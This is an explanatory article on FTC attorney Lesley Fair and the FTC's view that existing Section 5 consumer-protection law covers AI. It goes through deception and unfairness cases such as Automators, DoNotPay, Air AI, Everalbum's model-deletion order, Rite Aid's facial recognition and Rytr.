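# Lesley Fair and the FTC's position that existing consumer-protection law covers AI

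## Who Lesley Fair is and what law the FTC applies to AI

Lesley Fair is an American lawyer who spent 37 years in the Bureau of Consumer Protection of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices false advertising, consumer fraud and anticompetitive conduct. For years she explained the agency's cases to businesses on its Business Blog, in plain English and with many puns. She approached posts about artificial intelligence in much the same way as posts about phone plans or diet pills, asking whether a company had told its customers the truth and treated them fairly. Lina Khan, who chaired the commission from June 2021 to January 2025, later summed up the same position by saying that the law contains "no AI exemption".

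Before joining the FTC, Fair clerked for Fred Shannon, a federal district judge in Texas, and worked as staff counsel to the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, according to a biographical note from Notre Dame Law School. At the agency she investigated deceptive advertising and consumer fraud. She also taught as an adjunct at Catholic University's law school from 1984 and wrote a monthly column for a retail trade magazine. Advertising lawyers knew her from conferences. Mudge, Kaufman and colleagues (2024) recall in *FTC Consumer Protection Updates* that she handed out a running outline of FTC precedent with her keynote talks there.

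On 16 September 2024 Samuel Levine, then the bureau's director, told an advertising conference that Fair was leaving that year and that he had declared the day "Lesley Fair Day" at the FTC. In the published remarks, *A Record of Results for American Consumers* (2024), he thanked her for running the blog and for advising younger lawyers and several bureau directors. The legal podcast Our Curious Amalgam marked her retirement with an interview, *Who Is Lesley Fair?*, whose hosts introduced her as "the voice of the FTC", a description already in use. By June 2025 she was lecturing in law at George Washington University. Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, after she had left, so nothing the FTC has published under him is her work.

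### How Fair wrote up a case

Several people wrote for the blog, but Fair wrote the most. She wrote six of ten consecutive posts on the FTC website from autumn 2019, and five of nine from 2023.

Her posts about cases usually follow the same order, and her FTC post on Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, is a good example. Fair begins with something familiar, here holiday photos full of friends' faces. She then recounts what the company did, in date order, and quotes the words its customers saw on their screens. Next she describes the charges, adding "according to the complaint" or "the complaint alleges" because the company has settled and no court has found the facts. She then explains what the proposed order requires Everalbum to delete, what it bars the company from misrepresenting, and when the company must ask permission. She ends with lessons for other companies, each a short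 instruction with a reason, and uses puns throughout the post ("face up to their obligation").

The lessons in Fair's posts deserve the closest reading, since a settlement binds only the company that signs it. One of the two lessons in the Everalbum post is that a company's facial recognition practices may matter a lot to consumers. Fair supported this by noting that once the app offered users a choice, about 25% of those who made a selection turned the feature off. That figure is also legal evidence, because under deception law it matters whether a statement bears on consumers' decisions.

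### Section 5 and its tests

Fair's conference outline explains the law. A version revised in October 2023 appears in a lawyers' course handbook as Fair (2024), in *Federal Trade Commission Advertising Enforcement*. It carries a notice that it does not reflect the opinions of the FTC. The starting point is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Deception and unfairness have separate tests, and a company can fail one while passing the other.

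A company commits deception when it says or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it bears on their decision to buy or use the product. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone lost money or believed the claim, or that the company meant to mislead. A shopkeeper who sells a watch as waterproof has deceived the buyer if it stops in the rain, even if the shopkeeper trusted the label. Companies are responsible for what an advertisement implies as well as what it states.

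A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A garage that keeps customers' card numbers and adds charges nobody ordered would meet all three conditions, because the losses add up, the customers cannot see them coming, and only the garage gains. Congress put this test into the statute in 1994. It also allowed the commission to consider established public policy as evidence, but not to make public policy the primary basis for calling a practice unfair.

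Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must have for an objective claim before making it. The FTC first announced this duty in a 1972 case involving the drug company Pfizer. A bakery that advertises bread with half the sugar, for example, has to measure the sugar before it puts up the sign. If an advertiser promises a certain level of proof in the advertisement, it needs at least that much. Otherwise the commission decides case by case what counts as a reasonable basis. It considers the type of claim, the type of product, the benefits if the claim is true, the consequences if it is false, the ease and cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider enough. For health, safety and efficacy claims, it has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence", and a federal appeals court held in 1994 that customer satisfaction surveys do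 not meet that standard. The duty matters for AI because the FTC does not have to prove that a product fails, only that the seller lacked adequate grounds for claiming that it works.

Many FTC cases end in a consent order, a settlement that binds a company to specific terms, usually without an admission that it broke the law. The commissioners vote on a proposed order, take public comments for 30 days and then decide whether to make it final. A final order has the force of law, and the FTC warned in its Everalbum announcement that each violation could cost up to $43,280.

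That threat is important because the FTC has few ways to take money from a first offender. Fair explains that civil penalties are available when a company breaks an existing order or a specific FTC rule, or when it knowingly does something the commission has already condemned in a written decision. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019, for example, was for breaking a 2012 order. For almost forty years the agency could also ask courts for refunds under a different section of the Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the section did not allow them, which left only a narrower route to refunds. A consent order records what the commission was willing to allege and the company was willing to accept, but no judge tests the legal theory behind it. That limit applies to nearly every AI case the FTC has brought.

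### The argument that this law covers AI

The argument has three premises. The first is that Section 5 bans kinds of conduct and doesn't mention any particular technology. The cases in Fair's outline apply the same legal test to mouthwash, eggs, gasoline, brake pads and software. In 1977 an appeals court upheld an order that made the seller of Listerine retract its claim that the mouthwash prevented colds. In 2015 the commission settled with Oracle over allegedly deceptive claims about the security of its Java software. That settlement was a consent order, which is weaker authority than the Listerine ruling, but it shows that the agency was applying Section 5 to software well before the boom in generative AI.

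The second premise is that companies sell AI products, and use them on their customers, in commerce. This is obvious for a subscription chatbot but much less so for a system that an army builds for its own use.

The third premise is that these companies' claims and conduct can meet the tests. "Our software drafts contracts as well as a lawyer" is an objective claim, and the seller needs evidence for it just as a seller of brake pads needs evidence about stopping distances. A company that promises to leave customers' photos alone and then trains a model on them has misled those customers, even if the model works well. A company that made no promise can still act unfairly if it relies on a faulty system that injures people who could not avoid the harm.

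The FTC can therefore act against such conduct without waiting for a new statute. This modest conclusion is hard to dispute. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners in 2024, voted for four of the five cases in that year's Operation AI Comply, a group of actions over AI-related claims and services. Critics of the commission under Ferguson accept this point too. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, attacked a proposed FTC policy statement on deception by AI companies as "a gross abuse of the Commission's authority", but assumed that Section 5 lets the agency pursue deceptive or unfair practices. The main disagreements are about whether particular conduct meets the tests.

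The law does not cover every harm AI can cause. An accurate advertisement for software that puts bookkeepers out of work deceives nobody, and a lost job is not an injury to a consumer. A practice is not unfair if customers could reasonably have avoided the injury or if the product's benefits outweigh it. The restriction on public policy prevents the commission from condemning an AI system mainly because it conflicts with a wider social aim. Some businesses, including banks, are outside Section 5 altogether. The section also gives the FTC no power to license an AI model or inspect it before release, so the agency mostly acts after a company has made its claim or caused harm.

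### Where the slogan came from, and who wrote the AI posts

The phrase "no AI exemption" is Khan's. In April 2023, when the FTC and three other federal agencies pledged to enforce their existing laws against misuse of automated systems, she said in the FTC (2023) announcement that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Levine made the same point about biometric data the next month, telling companies to obey the law "regardless of the technology they are using", in a release reposted as PogoWasRight's *FTC Warns About Misuses of Biometric Information and Harm to Consumers*. Khan repeated her line that October at a public discussion of generative AI. *FTC Chair Lina Khan No AI Exemptions* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, reports that the commissioners there agreed unanimously that their long-standing powers reached some uses of AI. All the sitting commissioners were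 then Democrats, so the Republican votes of 2024 are better evidence of bipartisan agreement. Khan used the phrase again in the FTC announcement of Operation AI Comply.

Fair's Everalbum post discusses facial recognition, models and algorithms, and a company's duty to substantiate what it tells people. It conveys the same idea without using the phrase or the words "artificial intelligence", and it offers no general theory of how the law applies to new technology. EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021) dates the settlement to 11 January 2021, five months before Khan became chair, when a Republican, Joseph Simons, still led the agency.

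Andrew Smith, the bureau's director under Simons, had written this way before Fair, in an April 2020 post on AI and automated decisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update FTC Provides Guidance on Use of AI and Algorithms* (2020), Smith pointed out that such decisions were not new and that the FTC had long experience with them. He advised being open with consumers, explaining decisions, treating people fairly, checking the data and accepting accountability.

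Smith's post was general guidance, and so were most of the FTC posts on AI that lawyers came to know best. Fair wrote none of the following:

- Elisa Jillson, an FTC attorney, wrote the April 2021 post on truth, fairness and equity in AI. She urged companies to keep to "established FTC consumer protection principles", in words quoted by Jercich, in *'Hold yourself accountable' on keeping AI unbiased*. She also went further than Smith. The law firm Wiley, in *FTC Outlines Approach to Discrimination in AI and Foreshadows Potential Enforcement*, read her post as a warning that the FTC would use Section 5 against the sale and use of biased algorithms. In 2023 she wrote the post on Amazon's Alexa and Ring cases.
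- Michael Atleson, of the Division of Advertising Practices, wrote "Keep your AI claims in check" in February 2023, which Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* covered as a warning to the whole industry.
- Julia Solomon Ensor wrote the post that accompanied the 2024 sweep, the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024).

Fair herself wrote mostly about particular cases and events. In autumn 2019 she announced an FTC workshop on voice cloning and noted that software that could restore people's lost voices could also help fraudsters. She wrote the Everalbum post and, later, one on a business-opportunity scheme called Automators. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When the FTC Says AI Stands for Allegedly Inaccurate* credits the Automators post for the new meaning of "AI" in its title.

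Fair also influenced the style of the other posts, though how much is hard to measure. Atleson, who opened one AI article with a 1970s baseball pitcher, said in an interview with the trade newsletter FTCWatch that Fair's jokes and puns "really gave me the permission structure" to write about AI in the style he did (Weingarten, 2025, *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper*).

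## Deception: claims about AI that the seller cannot support

Most of the FTC's AI cases have been about advertising, and in these the agency relies on the duty of substantiation. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot "answers tax questions as accurately as an accountant". The FTC starts with how a reasonable buyer would understand the claim. Here, the buyer would expect the chatbot to be right about as often as an accountant on the questions people bring to accountants, and the company's evidence has to support that. A high score on a multiple-choice exam would probably not be enough, because customers don't ask multiple-choice questions. A better test would put realistic questions to the chatbot and to some accountants and have a qualified person mark both sets of answers. The company needs the results before the advertisement runs, and a good score obtained after the FTC starts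 asking cannot support the earlier claim. If the company later switches to a different model, the old test may no longer support the claim.

Michael Atleson's February 2023 post for the FTC gave advertisers a short checklist for AI claims. *FTC Reminds Advertisers to Keep AI Claims in Check*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, lists four questions, including whether the company is exaggerating what its product can do and whether it is promising that the product does something better than a product without AI. That comparison is expensive to support because the seller has to test both products.

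The FTC can attack an AI claim as false or as unsubstantiated. If a seller claims that its chatbot handles taxes as well as accountants do, the FTC would have to show that the chatbot does worse to prove the claim false. It doesn't need to show this to charge that the claim is unsubstantiated, because anyone who states a fact about a product implies having grounds for it. A seller who guessed has therefore misled the buyer, even if the guess turns out to be right.

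Claims about what the software does need different evidence from claims about what the buyer will earn. A test can show whether a program picks products that sell. But users' earnings depend on their costs, their competitors and the rules of the marketplace, so a seller who promises income needs records of what typical customers earned. The FTC's best-known early AI advertising case involved both kinds of claim.

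### Automators AI

In August 2023 the FTC sued Automators AI and its owners, Roman Cresto, John Cresto and Andrew Chapman, who had earlier traded as Empire Ecommerce. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023), they sold online stores on Amazon and Walmart and promised to run them for the buyers. Buyers typically paid Empire $10,000 to $125,000 upfront, plus $15,000 to $80,000 in working capital, and agreed to give up 35% of any profit. The sellers promised monthly profit margins of 8% to 20% and said they used "AI machine learning" to maximize revenue. One advertisement offered "$4k-$6k consistently monthly net profit". They later sold packages under the Automators name for $35,000 to $65,000. They also sold a coaching course, typically for $5,000, with advertisements about using ChatGPT and similar tools to reach $10,000 a month.

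The FTC alleged that almost no buyers earned the advertised income and that most lost their whole investment. Amazon suspended most of the stores within months, mainly for breaking its rules on dropshipping, in which a store has another retailer send goods straight to the customer. By June 2022, fewer than 10% of the stores Empire managed were active and making sales. Several former employees told the agency that Empire had completely fabricated its profit projections. The FTC put the total harm at more than $22 million.

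Empire's website claimed that the company "integrates AI machine learning into the automation process" and that this increased revenue and margins. That claim can be run through each element of deception:

- **A representation.** Empire said outright that it used the software and that the software raised income. A reader would also gather that a store bought from Empire was likely to make money.
- **Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.** Most of the stores were heading for suspension, and buyers could not see the company's records. The sellers did publish disclaimers, but in small type, well below the large colored profit figures, and the FTC argued that these cured nothing.
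- **Material.** A person deciding whether to put $10,000 or more into a store cares a great deal about whether it will earn anything.
- **No reasonable basis.** The sellers needed evidence that the software raised revenue, and figures for what typical customers earned. A disclaimer on the Automators website read, "We do not track the typical results of our customers". Its author presumably meant it as protection, but it admits that the company lacked the evidence an earnings claim requires.

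The formal charges were narrower than this exercise. The only count based on Section 5 alone alleged that the earnings claims were "false, misleading, or were not substantiated at the time". Five more counts cited the Business Opportunity Rule, which requires sellers of such schemes to have written proof of earnings claims and to give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay. Another count concerned contract terms that barred unhappy customers from criticizing the company. The complaint also sought relief for the rule violations, which were one of the routes to refunds that the *AMG* decision left open.

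The court froze the defendants' assets within days, and they settled in February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2024) records that they neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It bars them from making any earnings claim unless they already have written proof that the figure is typical for similar customers. The judgment was about $21.8 million, which the FTC partly suspended because the defendants could not pay it all. They gave up assets worth millions of dollars to fund refunds, and everyone except Chapman and his company accepted a permanent ban on selling e-commerce opportunities or coaching.

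### The objection that the case merely mentioned AI

A week after the case became public, the National Law Review's *The FTC and the Mere Mention of AI* (2023) said the case "hardly involves AI at all". The FTC had not alleged that anyone misused AI or even used it. One of the advertisements listed AI alongside two other tools, Grabbly and Priceblink. On this view, the FTC had brought a fairly ordinary business-opportunity case, put "AI" in the headline of its press release, and received news coverage that such cases rarely get.

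Other lawyers read the same complaint differently. Mintz (2023) placed false claims about AI "at the heart" of it. Frankfurt Kurnit thought the rest of the case was hardly newsworthy and told advertisers to focus on the AI parts.

The complaint supports the objection. No count separately challenges the AI claim, and every count would survive if all mentions of AI were removed. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the FTC can judge how well an AI system works, and including it in a tally of "AI cases" overstates how much AI the agency has examined.

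The case is still a good example of the FTC's position, because the FTC holds that AI doesn't change the test. Kelley Drye's *Can't Lie About Your AI* acknowledges that the AI claims were only part of the alleged deception, but describes making sure claims are truthful and substantiated as "a trail already blazed". Fair's own post supports this reading. It includes a joke that AI stands for "allegedly inaccurate", but her three lessons, reprinted in New Cloth Market's *Beware of Fraudulent Money Making AI Tools*, don't mention AI. She told companies to check whether the Business Opportunity Rule covers them, to substantiate earnings claims, and to delete contract terms that silence reviewers. She called the need for proof before making an objective claim "FTC 101".

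AI did affect one part of the outcome, a separate term in the final order that forbids the defendants to misrepresent that a product will use AI machine learning to maximize revenues or improve its effectiveness. The term applies to anything they sell, including products unrelated to online stores.

### NGL and the promise of AI moderation

The company behind NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, told parents and schools that "world class AI content moderation" filtered out bullying and harmful language. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the filter often failed. A news outlet had reported that messages such as "You're fat" and "Everyone hates you" got through.

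Fair probably wrote the business-blog post on the case. The FTC's *Anonymous messaging app targeting teens* (2024) appears on the agency's search site without a byline, but the privacy blog PogoWasRight reposted it on the day of the announcement and credited it to "Leslie Fair" (2024), misspelling her first name. The style is certainly hers. The post suggests that NGL, short for "not gonna lie", might stand for "Not Gonna be Legal", and it closes with three lessons.

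In the second lesson she wrote that "AI-related claims aren't puffery" but objective statements that need substantiation. Puffery is praise so vague that no reasonable buyer treats it as fact. Her sentence is right about NGL but too broad as a general rule, because "world class" might well be puffery if it stood alone. But anyone can test a promise to filter out bullying by sending the app abusive messages and counting how many arrive. The promise is also material, because a parent deciding whether to allow the app would care whether the filter works.

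NGL and two of its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18. The complaint also covered children's privacy, hidden weekly charges, and fake messages that the company sent to its own users to sell subscriptions, so the payment cannot be attributed to the AI claim alone. According to the FTC, the order addresses the AI claim by barring the defendants from misrepresenting what any AI technology can do, including its ability to filter out cyberbullying. The FTC opened a refund process in January 2026.

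All five commissioners voted for the case. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to any suggestion that marketing anonymous messaging to teenagers is always unlawful. He did not discuss the moderation claim, but he wrote that Section 5 forbids anonymous fraud "no differently than it forbids other forms of deception". Khan had been making a similar argument about AI.

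### Operation AI Comply and the robot lawyer

On 25 September 2024, nine days after Levine announced Fair's departure, the FTC presented five cases as Operation AI Comply. Three were against schemes much like Automators. Ascend Ecom had allegedly taken at least $25 million from customers, and FBA Machine more than $15.9 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders charged as much as $35,000 for a store. The Automators complaint had already named Ascend as the firm that Automators seemed to be working with most recently. The fourth case, against the writing tool Rytr, rested partly on a claim of unfairness and split the commission.

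In a post for the FTC, Julia Solomon Ensor explained the sweep in Fair's manner, writing that "a lie in robot's clothing is still a lie". She said the agency checks whether a product uses AI as advertised and, if it does, whether it works as the seller claims. She also warned that a company cannot tell customers a product has AI inside just because it used an AI tool to develop the product.

The remaining case was against DoNotPay, a British subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". This dispute was about what the AI itself could do. The company told customers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time". It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of kinds of legal violation, using only the customer's email address.

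DoNotPay called its service a "robot lawyer" and promised valid legal documents. Together, those claims tell buyers that the service can do a lawyer's work, though "robot lawyer" alone could pass for a slogan. Supporting them would take a comparison with human lawyers, such as a test in which experienced lawyers grade documents without knowing whether the chatbot or a colleague wrote them. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot's output matched a human lawyer's, and that it had not hired or retained any attorneys. Those two allegations are enough for a charge that the claim was unsubstantiated.

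DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order lets the company keep selling legal software, and it can claim that the software replaces a professional if it has evidence. The commissioners approved the final version 5–0 on 16 January 2025, according to the trade site Everything-PR, just before Ferguson became chairman. Because DoNotPay settled, no judge has decided how well a robot lawyer must perform or how much testing would be enough.

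### The same theory under Ferguson

Ferguson had voted for the DoNotPay case, and the commission he chaired kept bringing similar cases. It also finished several that the Khan commission had started. The owner of FBA Machine accepted a permanent ban on selling business opportunities, with a partly suspended judgment that Advertising Law Updates, a law-firm blog, puts at more than $15.7 million. Two operators of Ecom Genie, a scheme the FTC had sued over in October 2024, also settled.

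In March 2025 the FTC sued Click Profit, which promised "passive income" from online stores and advertised an "AI supercomputer". A fifth of its customers earned nothing after hosting fees and another third earned less than $2,500, according to Benesch's *One Year In, FTC's "Operation AI Comply" Continues Under New Administration* (2025). Unlike in its case against Automators, the FTC alleged that the company's claim to use advanced AI was itself false. The defendants settled that August, accepting judgments of $13.6 million and $7.3 million, both partly suspended, and bans on selling business opportunities and making false claims about AI.

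In April 2025, the FTC announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Benesch reports that the FTC put the true figure at 53%, slightly better than a coin toss. A teacher who trusted the advertised figure could wrongly accuse a student of cheating. Workado paid no penalty, but it had to stop advertising the tool's accuracy without proof and write to its customers. According to a later National Law Review article, Workado told them that the FTC believed it had lacked proof, and promised to make no more accuracy claims "unless we can prove them".

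In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to drop investigations and orders based on legal theories that unduly burden AI. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* presumed that the instruction did not cover straightforward cases about deceptive marketing. The FTC sued Air AI in August, which suggests that the presumption was right.

Air AI claimed that the software it sold could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes, with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", and do the whole job of a full-time sales agent. Access cost $15,000 to $30,000, and a license to resell the software cost $25,000 to $100,000. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), the software often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address. Users had to script an answer to every likely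 question. One licensee spent months building an agent to discuss floor plans for a building company. The agent read its private instructions aloud, hung up on people moments after they picked up, and made up answers when the script had none.

The company also made earnings claims. It told licensees that a small client with ten AI agents would bring them about $10,000 a year, and that a client with 12,000 agents would bring $1 million a month. Both figures come to about $83 per agent per month, but there was no sign that licensees could find such clients, and the FTC alleged that most could not resell the software at all. Air AI also promised refunds that it rarely paid. In August 2024 one of its owners told customers that the company was completely out of cash, but it kept selling licenses.

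The FTC estimated that customers had paid Air AI about $19 million. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks to Ban Air AI From Marketing Business Opportunities* reports that the company and its owners settled on 24 March 2026 and accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. Everything-PR reports a judgment of $18 million, largely suspended, with $50,000 for consumers. If that figure is right, customers will recover about a quarter of one percent of what they paid. The headline judgments in these cases are a much better guide to the alleged harm than to the compensation customers receive. This also applies to Growth Cave, a business-opportunity and credit-repair scheme with some AI claims, which settled in January 2026 for judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended.

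### Old rules and newer claims

Both commissions applied the same legal test, which required sellers to have evidence for a claim before making it. Both also alleged violations of the Business Opportunity Rule whenever a seller promised income. Most of the cases were still get-rich schemes, now with AI presented as the secret of success. By August 2026, the law firm Troutman (2026) was reporting that false "powered by AI" claims faced "serious and growing scrutiny" from private litigants as well as the FTC.

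The newer claims present AI as a worker or a measuring instrument. DoNotPay said its software could replace a lawyer, and Air AI said the same about sales agents. Workado gave a figure for its product's accuracy. The Khan commission had already pursued CRI Genetics over the accuracy of DNA reports supposedly matched by an AI algorithm, but Workado's figure described the AI itself. These claims test the FTC's position harder than Automators did, because the agency has to know what the software can do, or at least what the seller did to find out. So far it has mostly faced sellers with little or no evidence. A company with a respectable test that the FTC considers too small, or too unlike real use, would be much harder to beat and might prefer to fight in court.

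## Unfair use of AI and orders to delete models

Everalbum also got into trouble over its claims, in this case about customers' photos. In February 2017 the company added a feature to its photo app, Ever, that grouped pictures by the faces in them. Fair recounts in her FTC post that the company turned on face recognition for every user and gave them no way to turn it off. In May 2018 it began asking for permission, but only in Texas, Illinois, Washington state and the European Union, which already restricted the use of biometric data. A help page then told users that having face recognition turned on meant they had agreed to it. This was untrue for most of Ever's millions of users, because the company gave them no choice until April 2019.

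Over two years, Everalbum also took millions of images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop its own face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, even though it had told some of them that closing an account would permanently delete everything.

The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts, and the face data of users who had never agreed to face recognition. It also had to delete every face recognition model and algorithm it had developed with users' pictures. This remedy, known as algorithm deletion, requires a company to destroy wrongly obtained or used data and the models built from it. The commissioners made the order final by a 4–0 vote on 7 May 2021, according to the FTC (2021).

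### Why deleting the data is not enough

A company trains face recognition software by running it on many photos and adjusting its internal numbers until it can tell the people apart. After that, the software works without the photos. If the FTC had ordered Everalbum to delete only the photos, the company could have kept selling the software it had trained on them.

Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* makes the same argument and traces the remedy to the FTC's earlier case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook data. Everalbum paid no fine, so losing the models was the main penalty. *FTC Orders AI Company to Delete its Model* (Higgins, 2021) quotes Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, who wanted the FTC to "deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build" with unlawfully collected images of people's faces.

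In 2022 the FTC used the remedy in a case against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-management program for children and teenagers. The FTC alleged that the companies had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), they paid $1.5 million and had to delete the personal information they had collected from children before the settlement. They also had to delete any "affected work product", including models and algorithms developed with improperly obtained data. The FTC announced that its commissioners had voted 5–0 to send the case to the Justice Department. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, so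 the case had support from both.

The Alexa and Ring cases followed in 2023. The FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let all its employees and contractors view customers' videos, partly to train algorithms, and that some of them had spied on customers. It also alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa voice recordings permanently and undermined parents' right to have them deleted. In an FTC post, Elisa Jillson explained that under the unfairness test the agency considers both AI's harms to consumers and its potential benefits. Better speech recognition therefore did not justify keeping recordings without proper safeguards.

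Jillson grouped the Alexa and Ring orders with those against Everalbum, Kurbo and Cambridge Analytica. She wrote that together the orders required companies to delete data and to "delete or refrain from generating" products derived from it, such as models. An order only to refrain from generating models is much less burdensome for a company, because it can keep the models it already has.

### The legal basis and the problem of tracing

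The FTC Act does not mention destroying models. The argument for the remedy is that a company that keeps using such a model is still profiting from its violation, so an order to end the violation should cover the model. A company that refused to settle could reply that deleting the photos and keeping its promises would end the violation, and that destroying a useful model is a punishment. The Supreme Court's *AMG* decision concerned refunds, so it does not resolve this dispute. Everalbum, WW and Amazon all settled, so no judge had to decide it.

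The orders use broad language to define which models must be deleted. The order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which Mintz (2024) quotes, covers models "derived in whole or in part" from the images. Higgins describes the Everalbum order in similar terms. Read literally, those words cover a model trained on a million photos even if only one was wrongly used, and nobody has to measure how much that photo improved the model.

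Someone still has to know which photos went into which model, and usually only the company's own records can show that. Tracing is harder when a company builds a new model by adjusting an old one or training on the old one's output. The new model may never have processed a customer's photo, but it is still built on what the old model learned. The words "in part" probably cover the new model, though a company with a valuable model would have a strong reason to argue otherwise.

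The remedy also affects companies unequally. In 2021, Higgins pointed out that a small firm might close if it lost its main model, while a large one could collect other data and rebuild within days or weeks. He put the computing cost of training at up to millions of dollars. The largest models now cost far more, so a big company would have more to lose and more reason to fight the order in court.

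### Rite Aid

Unlike Everalbum, which broke its promises, Rite Aid had made its shoppers no promises about face recognition. It did not tell them it was using the technology and instructed employees not to reveal it. The FTC filed a complaint based on unfairness in December 2023 and settled the case at the same time.

Fair's FTC post describes how the system worked. Between 2012 and 2020, employees in hundreds of stores built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid accused of committing or attempting crimes there. The company told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the watchlist pictures were of poor quality, including stills from security cameras and snapshots from employees' phones. When a shopper's face seemed to match a picture, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees had instructions to approach most people on the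 list, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The software often picked out the wrong person. In one five-day period it sent more than 900 alerts for a single image, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The person in the picture would have had to visit about 26 stores a day to set them all off. In May 2020 employees in the Bronx added another picture, which led to more than 1,000 alerts over the next several months, about 99% of them in the Los Angeles area.

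Rite Aid had done little to prevent such errors. According to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023), Rite Aid did not ask either of its two suppliers whether their technology had been tested for accuracy. The first had warned in writing that it did not guarantee accuracy. Rite Aid regularly broke its own rules on picture quality. It trained employees to use the system but told them little or nothing about false matches. It also failed to track how many alerts were wrong, which is why Fair's post gives no overall error rate, although the FTC alleged thousands of false matches.

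The FTC said Rite Aid acted unfairly by using face recognition without reasonable safeguards. It alleged that employees followed innocent shoppers around, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children and sent some away without their prescriptions. The alleged injury was substantial because it included concrete harms, such as missed prescriptions and confrontations with the police, and not only embarrassment, which might be a weak basis for a federal case. Rite Aid had told employees to act on the alerts and had hardly taught them to question the results, which would have weakened any argument that the employees, rather than the software, caused the injuries.

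Shoppers could not reasonably avoid the injury, because they did not know about the system. A sign at the door would have only partly helped, because innocent people have no reason to expect that a computer will mistake them for thieves, and some may have no other pharmacy nearby.

Rite Aid's best argument would have been that a system that reliably recognized repeat thieves could help other shoppers, because theft raises prices and can put employees in danger. But the FTC was objecting to the missing safeguards, so the right comparison is with the same system after proper testing, with clear pictures and trained employees. Skipping those steps saved Rite Aid some money and effort but also sent employees after the wrong people, which does nothing to stop theft.

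The FTC also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women shoppers faced a higher risk of a false match. This disparity made the harm worse and easier to foresee, but the unfairness charge would have worked just as well if the software had misidentified everyone equally often. After Jillson's 2021 post, some lawyers had expected the FTC to argue that bias alone violates Section 5, but the case does not establish that. Mintz therefore went a little too far in taking the case as proof that the agency's promise to police discriminatory AI was "more than just rhetoric".

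The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the images it had collected, along with any models or algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it used a similar system again, it would first need solid proof that the system was accurate, and it would have to notify people in writing when it added them to a watchlist. The complaint also accused Rite Aid of breaking a 2010 order on data security, so not all of the settlement's terms concern AI. The commissioners approved the case 3–0, but all three were Democrats, so the vote doesn't show whether Republicans accept this use of unfairness.

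### Rytr and tools that other people may misuse

The FTC charged Rytr, which sold a writing tool, because its customers might use the tool to deceive other people, whereas Rite Aid had used a faulty system on its own customers. The tool offered more than 40 kinds of text, including emails, song lyrics and product reviews. For a review, a user entered a product title or some keywords and chose a tone, and the software wrote up to three drafts. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month. The FTC announced the case in September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply.

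The majority argued that the software added specific details the user had not supplied, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* explains that the victims would be shoppers who trusted the reviews and honest businesses that lost sales. The best evidence was that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 drafts, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for generating so many.

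The majority concluded that the review tool had little or no legitimate use, and charged Rytr with unfairness and with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong*, and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

The means-and-instrumentalities theory goes back to a 1922 case in which the Supreme Court held a clothing maker responsible for false wool labels, even though the shops that bought its goods knew the truth. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that the theory covers misleading sales material and products with no honest use, such as punch boards made for illegal lotteries. He argued that the seller of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows or has reason to know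 that the buyer will use it to break the law; otherwise, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be liable too. He also warned that the FTC's case restricted a tool for speech, which the First Amendment protects, and wrote that the agency "should not bend the law to get at AI".

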